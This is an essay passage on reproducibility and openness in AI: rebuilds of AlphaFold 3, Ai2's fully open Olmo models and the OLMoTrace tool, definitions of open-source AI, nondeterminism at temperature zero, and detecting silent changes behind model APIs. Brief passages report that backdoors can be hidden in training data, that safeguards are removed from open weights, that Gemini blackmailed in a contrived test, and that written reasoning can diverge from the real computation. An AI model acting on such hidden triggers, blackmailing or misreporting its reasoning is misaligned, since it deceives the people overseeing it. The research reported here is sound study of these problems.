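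*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team trained the model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Different random seeds lead to different predictions, so the team normally ran the model with five seeds, generated five structures from each, and kept the one that the model rated most reliable.

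One test of AlphaFold 3 used PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with small molecules attached. A prediction succeeds if the small molecule's atoms are within two ten-billionths of a metre of their true positions, averaged as a root mean square. AlphaFold 3 did far better than Vina, a conventional program for this task, even though only Vina was given the protein's experimentally determined shape.

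### A paper without code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. Its supplement contained pseudocode, a readable description of an algorithm's steps that a computer cannot run. DeepMind had released the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, but for AlphaFold 3 it offered only a website, with a limit of ten predictions a day and a restricted choice of small molecules.

Six days later, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that the paper belonged on a company website. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The group expected turning the pseudocode into working software to take months. The website for running AlphaFold 3 did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central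 claims. Even if it had, running each PoseBusters case once would have taken six weeks at its limit of ten runs a day.

More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to Science Media Centre Spain. They included Haibe-Kains and at least three co-authors of his 2020 critique.

*Nature*'s policy, as the student publication GGR Newsletter quotes it, requires authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". The journal's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that *Nature* allows exceptions after weighing factors including biosecurity, and then works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode, which the reviewers receive.

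Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, an extract from *Nature*'s own news coverage, reports that DeepMind said it withheld the code to balance researchers' access against its business interests. Its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. Commercial interest seems a better explanation than biosecurity, since Skipper named no specific danger and DeepMind soon promised to release the model to academics within six months.

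DeepMind kept the promise on 11 November 2024, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, and the licence on Google DeepMind's current download page, *AlphaFold 3*, permits commercial use too. The weights are more restricted. Researchers must request them from DeepMind, which decides who gets them, and the terms forbid commercial use and using the model's predictions to train similar models. DeepMind has released the code for running the trained model but not the code for training it.

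### The rebuilds

The first rebuilds came out before DeepMind released its code or soon after, so their developers worked largely from the paper. They could train on public structures, but had to write the training code themselves and decide what to do where the paper was ambiguous.

The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, with weights but no training code. Its technical report gives a success rate of 77% on PoseBusters, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The difference is about four of the 428 cases, so the two models did about equally well. Chai-1 can also use the output of a separate language model trained on protein sequences, so it is not a strict copy of AlphaFold 3.

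Jeremy Wohlwend, Gabriele Corso and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November 2024, along with its training code and data. They trained it for 68,000 steps with 128 examples each. By their account, AlphaFold 3 had taken nearly 150,000 steps with 256 examples each, or about four times the computing time. They still reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's on tests that included targets from CASP15, a round of the field's regular prediction contest. This suggests that the design can reach that accuracy without DeepMind's exact training schedule.

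ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built Protenix. In their 2025 report, its developers say they had to depart from DeepMind's published description by clarifying ambiguous steps, correcting typographical errors and adjusting some details after seeing how their own model behaved. They too reported strong results against older specialised models.

OpenFold3 is the most ambitious attempt to copy AlphaFold 3 faithfully. A group of universities and companies led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University released a preview in October 2025. By then DeepMind's code was available, and the team studied it closely, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The code would have answered many questions about the architecture, but not about the training.

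OpenFold3's training data contain about 13 million structures, according to NVIDIA, which hosts the model. Only about 400,000 come from experiments, and versions of AlphaFold 2 predicted the rest. Training used about 20 million samples, each a portion of a structure. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 3 partly on its older models' predictions, to make it less likely to predict structure in parts of proteins that have none. OpenFold3 is therefore not fully independent of AlphaFold 3. If both make the same mistake, it may come from AlphaFold 2's predictions.

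The preview matched AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules but fell short elsewhere. Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*, a summary of the developers' white paper by a software company, gives these results:

| Test | OpenFold3 preview compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins from CASP16, a later round of the contest | Slightly worse |
| Proteins with small molecules, from the Runs N' Poses benchmark | Worse, particularly for unfamiliar pockets |
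| Antibodies attached to their targets | Much worse |

In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released an improved version with its training data, training code and weights. The consortium described the model as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecules, but said its performance on antibodies still needed improvement. These are the developers' own comparisons, but anyone can now repeat them with the evaluation code.

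Other open models have followed. RosettaFold-3, which comes with its data, code and weights, narrowed the gap to AlphaFold 3, according to *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3*. In August 2026 the OpenBind project released a fully open model, OpenBind-0, with 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached. Colbert (2026) explains in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* that these structures are meant for testing how well models predict such structures. New structures are valuable because nearly all these models learn from the same public archive, so a model may do well on an older test partly because it was trained on similar examples.

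### Rerunning, retraining and rebuilding

Reproducing a model can mean rerunning, retraining or rebuilding it, and the models in this section differ in which of these they allow:

| | Google's breast cancer model | AlphaFold 3 | OpenFold3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the trained model | No | Approved non-commercial users | Anyone |
| Retrain it from the same code and data | No | No | Anyone with enough computing power |
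| Build another from the description | Possible, but only with restricted data | Several teams have | Possible |

A successful rerun shows that the model produces the reported outputs, but not that the test was fair. If the correct answers had leaked into the training data, the rerun would give the same inflated score. A failed rerun may mean that the original report was wrong, or that the rerun used a different version or fewer random seeds. Abramson and colleagues used 1,000 seeds for their main antibody results instead of the usual five, and accuracy kept improving up to that number.

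The standard AlphaFold 3 model was trained on structures released up to September 2021, and PoseBusters contains structures from 2021 onwards, so the training data may include some of the test answers. DeepMind therefore trained a second model for this test, using only structures released by September 2019. Running the standard model on PoseBusters does not repeat the published experiment. DeepMind published the second model's predictions with the paper, so outsiders could check from the start how DeepMind had scored them.

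Retraining a model tests whether the released materials are complete and whether the original result depended on one lucky training run. If it fails, the developers may have left out a step, or the result may depend on the random seed or the hardware. Even a successful retraining will probably repeat any mistake in the code or data. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* warns that released code may not run, may lack critical details or may not produce the published results, so the release of code alone is weak evidence that a result can be reproduced. OpenFold3's developers, like those of the language model OLMo, have released enough for others to try retraining their model.

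Building another model from the description is the best test of the method, because the new team writes its own code and is less likely to copy a hidden mistake. The success of Chai-1 and Boltz-1 is good evidence that DeepMind's design works and that its results did not depend on an undisclosed component. It does not confirm every detail of the paper, since the teams changed some of them.

A rebuild's failures are harder to interpret than its successes. OpenFold3's weakness on antibodies might come from a gap in DeepMind's description, a difference in the data, too little training or a mistake by the OpenFold team. DeepMind's training code would help narrow down the cause. A failure may also be temporary. DeepMind never released its chess program AlphaZero, and one reader commented on Retraction Watch's article that a volunteer rebuild, Leela Chess Zero, was clearly weaker. Another replied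 that Leela had probably overtaken AlphaZero years ago.

### Equal accuracy from different weights

The OpenFold Consortium describes *OpenFold3-preview* as "aiming to be a bitwise reproduction" of AlphaFold 3, which would mean a copy exact to the last binary digit. This presumably applies only to the design, since even DeepMind would find it hard to reproduce exactly the same weights in a second training run. A rebuilt model has the same kind of architecture but different weights, which may produce equally good predictions in a different way.

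Comparing the nine-number network described at the beginning with an alternative makes this easy to see. The original computes max(0, x + y) − 2·max(0, x + y − 1). The alternative also has two inner units and nine weights, but it computes max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x).

| x | y | Original | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |

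Both networks are right on the first four rows. A team that had only those rows and the architecture could build the rival and truthfully report a perfect replication. The networks disagree on the last row because the original adds its inputs, while the rival computes the difference between them. Someone who worked out how the rival operates and assumed the original worked the same way would be wrong.

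AlphaFold 3 and its rebuilds are far too large to compare by eye like this. They may have learned similar methods, since their designs and data are similar, but neither equal scores on PoseBusters nor shared mistakes would prove it. For example, Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 always predicts a closed shape for the human protein cereblon, although experiments have found the protein open when no drug is attached. If OpenFold3 made the same mistake, the two models might work alike inside, or they might both have learned from an archive with too few open examples.

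Anyone can now examine OpenFold3, a close equivalent of AlphaFold 3. Science News describes OpenFold3 as "opening the black box" of AlphaFold 3, which is accurate if the phrase refers to secrecy. But OpenFold3's weights are as hard to interpret as DeepMind's, and interpreting them would explain OpenFold3 rather than AlphaFold 3.

Researchers have begun to study how protein models work internally. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, released the open structure predictor ESMFold2 in May and also studied the internal activity of ESMC, the companion language model. It reports that features derived from this activity capture principles of protein structure and function. Someone would have to look for such features in AlphaFold 3 separately. Academics who obtain DeepMind's weights can try. A drug company can't use those weights commercially, so it would have to study one of the rebuilds and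 would still not know whether AlphaFold 3 works the same way.

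## OLMo: a language model released with its data, code and weights

Like OpenFold3's developers, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, releases enough for others to try retraining its Olmo (formerly OLMo) language models. Anyone can download the finished weights, the training text, the training code, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

### What Ai2 releases

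Ai2 released the Olmo 3 family, which includes its largest fully open language models, in November 2025 and updated it as Olmo 3.1 a month later. The models in the family have either 7 billion or 32 billion weights. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe how they trained the larger model. The first stage used 5.5 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic papers and code. Two much shorter stages followed, one with selected material on subjects such as maths and programming, and one that added long documents. Ai2 then trained separate versions to chat ("Instruct") and to write out their reasoning before they answer ("Think").

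This took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. To make Olmo 3.1 Think, Ai2 continued training for another 21 days on 224 chips, which would add about $226,000 at the same price.

Olmo 3.1 Think does well for its size in Ai2's own tests. It scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 70.9% for Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It scored lower than Qwen on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with 57.5% compared with 67.3%.

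The newest release, from 30 November 2026, is a set of five smaller models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* gives their sizes as 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. They come with 1,707 checkpoints.

Developers of open-weight models release much less. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, has 671 billion weights (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Data Trail*), about 21 times as many as the larger Olmo 3. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1's weights, but most of what went into making them is private.

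| Item | Olmo 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights and code to run them | Yes | Yes |
| Written account of the method | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Yes, for every stage | No |
| Code that selected and cleaned the data | Yes | No |
| Training code | Yes | Some components |
| Checkpoints | Yes, throughout training | Only the base model and a sister model, R1-Zero |
| Training logs | Yes | No |

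Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3 names two other fully open model families, Apertus from Switzerland and Marin from Stanford. EleutherAI's Pythia, released in 2023, is an older example that researchers have used widely.

### Findings from weights, checkpoints, code and data

Anyone with a model's weights can see the probability it assigns to each word, and so can measure how likely it is to continue a passage word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, tested a range of open-weight models on 200 books and found that the amount memorised varied greatly with the model and the book. In extreme cases, the researchers could generate an entire book almost verbatim. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to keep their own copy of any model they study, because a developer can update or withdraw even an open-weight model.

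Checkpoints let researchers compare a model with earlier versions of itself, which the final weights alone don't allow. During the extra 21 days of training for Olmo 3.1 Think, its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose by more than 20 points. Longer training can also do harm. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues took two checkpoints of an early OLMo model with a billion weights, one after 2.3 trillion tokens of training and one after 3 trillion. After both were given the same further training in following instructions, the later checkpoint was more than 2% worse on several standard tests.

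Researchers can use the training code to repeat a stage of training with one change. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with Olmo's preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Ai2 reports that this stage improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the increased compliance to pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one did not, then tested corrections to the data.

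Few outsiders can afford to repeat the full training of a large model, but they can repeat that of a small one. Ai2 pretrained the smallest Olmicro model in about a day on a single machine with eight chips, whereas the largest took about a week on 16 such machines. A trend line through the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average score of 56.5 to within 0.3 points. This suggests that cheap experiments on small models can help predict the performance of more expensive ones, at least within this range of sizes.

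Olmo's published training data lets anyone check whether the model was trained on the answers to a test. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that rewarding one of Alibaba's open-weight models at random during further training raised its score on a maths test by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that such results can arise when test questions have leaked into earlier training data, but nobody outside Alibaba can search that model's data for the questions directly.

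### How OLMoTrace matches an answer to training documents

Ai2 also built a tool, OLMoTrace, that searches the training data for pieces of a model's response. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the version for OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. It searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. In one example, OLMo wrote that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and the tool found the same words in the training data. It works in five steps:

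1. **Find the longest matches.** Starting from each token in the response, the tool finds the longest stretch that appears word for word in the training data. It discards any match that continues past the end of a sentence, cuts a word in half or lies inside a longer match.
2. **Keep the most distinctive ones.** The tool multiplies together how common each token in a match is, and keeps the matches with the lowest results. Five words that each make up one in 50 tokens give about 3 in a billion. Three words that each make up one in 100,000 give one in a million billion, so the shorter match ranks higher. For a response of 458 tokens, the tool keeps 23 matches.
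3. **Retrieve documents.** It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. **Merge duplicates.** It joins overlapping matches and combines extracts from the same document.
5. **Rank the documents.** Documents that share more distinctive words with the question and response come first, and brighter colours mark the more relevant ones.

The first three steps take 4.46 seconds on average. Reading trillions of tokens for every response would take far too long, so Ai2 prepares an index with an entry for every position in the training text, sorted like a dictionary by the words that follow. The tool looks up where the response would belong in this order, which takes about 40 checks because each one halves the remaining list. The passage with the longest match must be just before or just after that place.

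### Why a match is not a cause

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents OLMoTrace as a way to identify and attribute memorised content. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, warning users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence for what it says.

In the Space Needle example, many web pages give the date of the fair, so the model might have written the same sentence even if the page on the user's screen had never existed. A match can also be a coincidence. OLMo solved a competition problem using the calculation 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, and OLMoTrace found it in the training data. The model may have memorised the calculation, or it may have learned to do such calculations from thousands of other examples.

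The tool can also miss a real source, because it only finds exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For extracts longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared.

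Exact matches with the training data may reveal little about a model's verdict. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo 2 and found that little of the text matched. Of the tokens that did, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. The decision's small share is partly to be expected, since a decision may be only a word or two long.

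The direct way to test whether a document caused a response is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for billions of documents is impossible, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate how much each document affected a response. Liu and colleagues considered even these too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech reduced the computation by sampling. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how they chose about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data, spread over 576 categories.

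The researchers found that Olmo's answers to questions about social situations depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people dealing with each other. Its answers about science and social science depended more on explanatory texts. They then used a technique that makes a model "unlearn" particular documents. Unlearning the most influential literature lowered Olmo's score on social questions more than unlearning random documents from the same category did. This is much better evidence of a cause than a verbatim match, but it concerns groups of documents and a general ability, not the source of any one sentence.

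### The dispute over the word "open"

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a definition of open source AI. It requires a developer to release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data and list where people can obtain or buy whatever is available, but does not have to supply the data itself.

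Critics said this abandoned the main principle of open source. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software projects, argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that people need the training data to reproduce how a system was built. The OSI replied that some data, such as medical records, cannot legally be published, and that a stricter rule would exclude every system trained on such data.

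A hospital may be able to offer only a description of its confidential records, but nobody can search a description for a leaked test question or a copied paragraph. The OSI's rule is still strict enough to exclude most models that people call open source. In the OSI's trials, the original OLMo and Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

Others prefer grades to a single standard. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three classes, and only the highest requires the training data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note the objection that grades compromise the meaning of openness, but think some nuance is necessary. The main levels of release are:

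| Level | What the developer provides | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (GPT-5, Gemini 3) | Access to a product | Ask questions and read the answers |
| Open-weight (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3) | Weights and code to run them | Run a fixed version and study its internals |
| Open source, as the OSI defines it | Weights, all code and a detailed description of the data | Also try to build an equivalent model |
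| Fully open (Olmo 3, Apertus) | Weights, all code and the data | Also search the data and repeat the training |

Some releases fall between these levels, such as one with public weights and training code but private data.

Michaelov and colleagues avoid the argument over definitions by considering what a researcher wants to find out. A closed model is enough for someone who only wants suggested solutions that people can check. Measuring how confident a model is in a medical diagnosis usually requires the probabilities it assigns to words, which outsiders can always obtain from an open-weight model. Asking a closed model how confident it is isn't enough, because its reply may not match those probabilities. This approach seems more useful than a single definition, because a paper can state which files its conclusions depend on, regardless of whether anyone calls the model open.

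### Arguments against releasing everything

Full release carries legal risks. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that more than 100 pending lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright. If a developer publishes its data, authors can easily check whether it includes their books, while a rival that used the same books in secret is harder to sue. Releasing the weights may also be a legal problem. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a book only if people can extract the book without much difficulty.

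Privacy is a related concern because text from the web contains personal information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make this information easier to find. Developers can filter it out only imperfectly.

Hohensinner and colleagues attribute the major companies' secrecy to economic interests. A developer that promises to publish all its data also loses access to some of the best material, because the owners of valuable text rarely agree to give it away. Some developers compromise by publishing most of their data.

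In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) focus on security and trust. They work at ETH Zurich, one of the institutions behind Apertus. They point out that anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards, and that knowledge of the data or training code can also help attackers. Developers can fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines, but robustly fixing a language model would probably require retraining it. Developers also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

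They also argue that full release does not let users verify where a model came from. Training the same model twice gives different weights, so a user who retrained Olmo and got different weights would not know whether Ai2 had published the wrong data. Very few users could afford to retrain it. A dishonest developer could also hide a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, in a few documents among billions. Existing techniques for proving that certain data produced certain weights are either unreliable or impractical for large models.

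Supporters of openness can answer some of these objections. Secrecy about copied books protects the developer, not the writers whose books were copied, and it may not work, since Cooper and colleagues found memorised books using only the weights. The security argument is strongest against releasing weights, which companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba already do, and weaker against releasing the data as well. Open data can also help defenders, as Goodfire's work on harmful requests shows. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) argue that openness lets many more people look for flaws and test developers' claims, but warn that releasing weights is irreversible.

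Zingg and colleagues seem right that a user still has to trust Ai2 to some extent. But a user of OLMo can search the data, examine the code and repeat part of the training to check whether the results match the logs and checkpoints. To deceive such a user, Ai2 would have to make all these files consistent with each other.

### What the files do not explain

The reasoning that Olmo writes before an answer, like Granite's, may not match the calculation that produces the answer. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* therefore overstates the model's transparency when it claims that users "can see exactly how the model reaches its conclusions".

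The data are too large to read. Glancing at each of the 1.26 billion documents for one second would take 40 years. Even the much smaller set of preference examples is hard to interpret, and Goodfire's researchers wrote that its instructions to the model "cannot be naively inspected, understood, and debugged". Their method showed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, an effect that nobody would have thought to test for.

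Finding a training example that seems responsible for a behaviour does not always show how to remove the behaviour. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) used Olmo's training questions, with answers written by another AI model, to study unwanted habits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed these two habits, but deleting the questions did not. The researchers did not know which features of the remaining examples passed the habits on. Olmo 3's training data also include AI-written reasoning, and if the model that wrote it is not fully open, part of Olmo's history remains hidden.

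The main thing missing from Olmo's release is an explanation of how the weights work. If Olmo 3 gives the year of the Seattle World's Fair, users can search the training data for every page with that date and look up all 32 billion weights, but no file identifies which weights store the date or how the model retrieves it. Finding out would require studying the model's internal activity, for instance by circuit tracing, which anyone can try because the weights are public.

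## Identical prompts, different answers: repeating a language model's run

A downloaded copy of Olmo will usually give different answers to the same prompt, because the software uses chance to pick each word from the model's probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the chance, so that the software always picks the most probable word. The same weights and prompt should then produce identical answers.

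*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The company's researchers gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the date of Feynman's birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The answers continued to diverge after that point.

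### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because the sum in brackets needs 20 digits and rounding removes the 1.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers does not vary at random when a language model answers a prompt. Its researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result every time. This contradicts a popular theory that answers differ because the chip's many cores work at once and each adds its result to a total as soon as it finishes.

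The order of the additions changes because of other users. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together, as a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the batch is small, the software splits each long sum among several cores to keep them busy, then adds up their partial results. Each core can work through a whole sum by itself when the batch is large.

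The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the word a model picks, because the computer rounds after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a word's score is the sum of 1,000 and seven 4s. A rival word scores 1,010. If the computer starts with 1,000 and adds the 4s one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1,000, and the rival scores higher. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 28, and the total rounds to 1,030, which beats the rival.

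| Server | Order of addition | Score | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same for each further 4 | 1,000 | The rival |
| Quiet | (1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4) + (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 1,000 + 16, which rounds to 1,020 | 1,020 | The first word |

The exact score is 1,028, so both results are slightly wrong. Real errors are usually much smaller relative to the scores, and they change which word the model chooses only when two words are nearly tied. But one changed word can alter the rest of the answer, because the model reads each chosen word before computing the next. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in models that write out their reasoning, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of argument and a different final answer. Changing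 the number or type of chips can also change the answer.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only how busy the server was changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. The scores of two competing models may differ by less than that.

### Fixing the order of addition

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests are in the batch. Engineers call such calculations batch-invariant. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman experiment with batch-invariant calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

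The remedy slows the server down because no single order is fastest for both small and large batches. In a test with a smaller model, the lab's server took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers in the normal way and 42 seconds with an improved version of the remedy. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, and recommended the new mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be greater for larger models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant calculations reduced the output of vLLM, a similar program, by up to 74%.

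Engineers have since found faster methods. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast calculations but fix the size of the batch. Their system reads each new prompt alone, then writes the answers in a batch that always has 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy requests. It produced 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, although it wastes most of its computation when few people are using the server. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server write using fast calculations whose order can vary, checks the words with a fixed-order calculation, and goes back if they do not match.

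In November 2026, Xin and colleagues came closest to normal speed. They noticed that many fast calculations are already batch-invariant, and that answers differ because the software switches between calculations as the load changes. Their system chooses which ones to use in advance. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than a normal server, while the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal.

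Those built-in modes also do not always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores a model gave every possible next token when the server handled the same text in different ways. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode, the scores from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B matched in every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the scores under one version of this mode matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server cut a long prompt into different pieces. Qin and colleagues built their own server, which passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and gave a computer-checked proof that its answers do not depend on the batch, subject to assumptions such as a correct compiler.

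Even a perfectly batch-invariant server guarantees the same answer only on the same kind of hardware with the same software. Image generators have the same problem as language models, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that no evaluation of an equivalent remedy for them was known.

### Repeatable training

Training has a further source of variation. When a training program calculates how to adjust the weights, several cores often add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so the popular theory is correct here. DeepSeek removed this variation from its training software. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each core keeps a separate total and the program then adds the totals in a fixed order. Engineers can then repeat the same steps to look for the cause if training suddenly goes wrong.

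Rounding can also spoil reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the better ones. One program usually writes the answers and another adjusts the weights. The two may round differently, so the second works from slightly wrong probabilities for the words the model chose. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the model's scores collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch. A statistical correction prevented the collapse, and training also went smoothly when the two programs agreed to the last digit. Xin and colleagues likewise saw a standard training run collapse while one with exact agreement remained stable.

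LMSYS also repeated a whole course of reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion weights, and the two runs produced identical curves. This weakens Zingg and colleagues' objection that retraining Olmo could not confirm its published data, because the differences between training runs seem to be partly an engineering problem. Retraining does not have to produce different weights, though a user would still need Ai2's exact software and hardware.

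### Changes behind one name

Repeating a run also requires the same model, and a customer who uses a model over the internet cannot be sure of getting the same one each time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists things a provider can change without renaming a model, including its weights, its hardware and the program that runs it. A provider may also quantize the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save money.

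Hidden instructions can change too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third.

To find out how common such changes are, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because of the batches, so the researchers compared the averages of 24 consecutive replies with those of the next 24. They reported a change only if the difference was far larger than usual for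 that endpoint.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Four others | 17 | 3 | 0.7 |

They found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, so public weights do not guarantee a stable service for people who rent a model instead of running their own copy. These figures do not show that open-weight models change much more often than closed ones, because most of the endpoints offered open-weight models.

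The researchers could not determine what had changed. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. A later study confirmed one such change. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts to which a model's two likeliest first words are almost tied. Near-ties make answers hard to repeat, but they also help detect changes, because even a slight change to the model can break the tie. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. For one of them, the provider Together AI had announced that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

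### Testing which model a service runs

A service may also have been running something other than the named model from the start. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked this for 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Because Meta had released the weights, they could generate answers from the genuine models for comparison.

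In the main test, the researchers asked each endpoint to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, collected an average of ten continuations per passage, and did the same with Meta's weights. They counted how often two continuations of the same passage had the same character in the same position. If an endpoint runs the genuine model, its continuations should resemble those from Meta's weights as much as they resemble each other. The researchers compared each endpoint with the weights at two common levels of precision, and an endpoint failed only if it differed from both.

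Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed this test or a similar one on programming and general questions, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Quantization or different settings can also change the answers, so this does not prove that Perplexity had substituted another model. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the researchers disclosed the connection.

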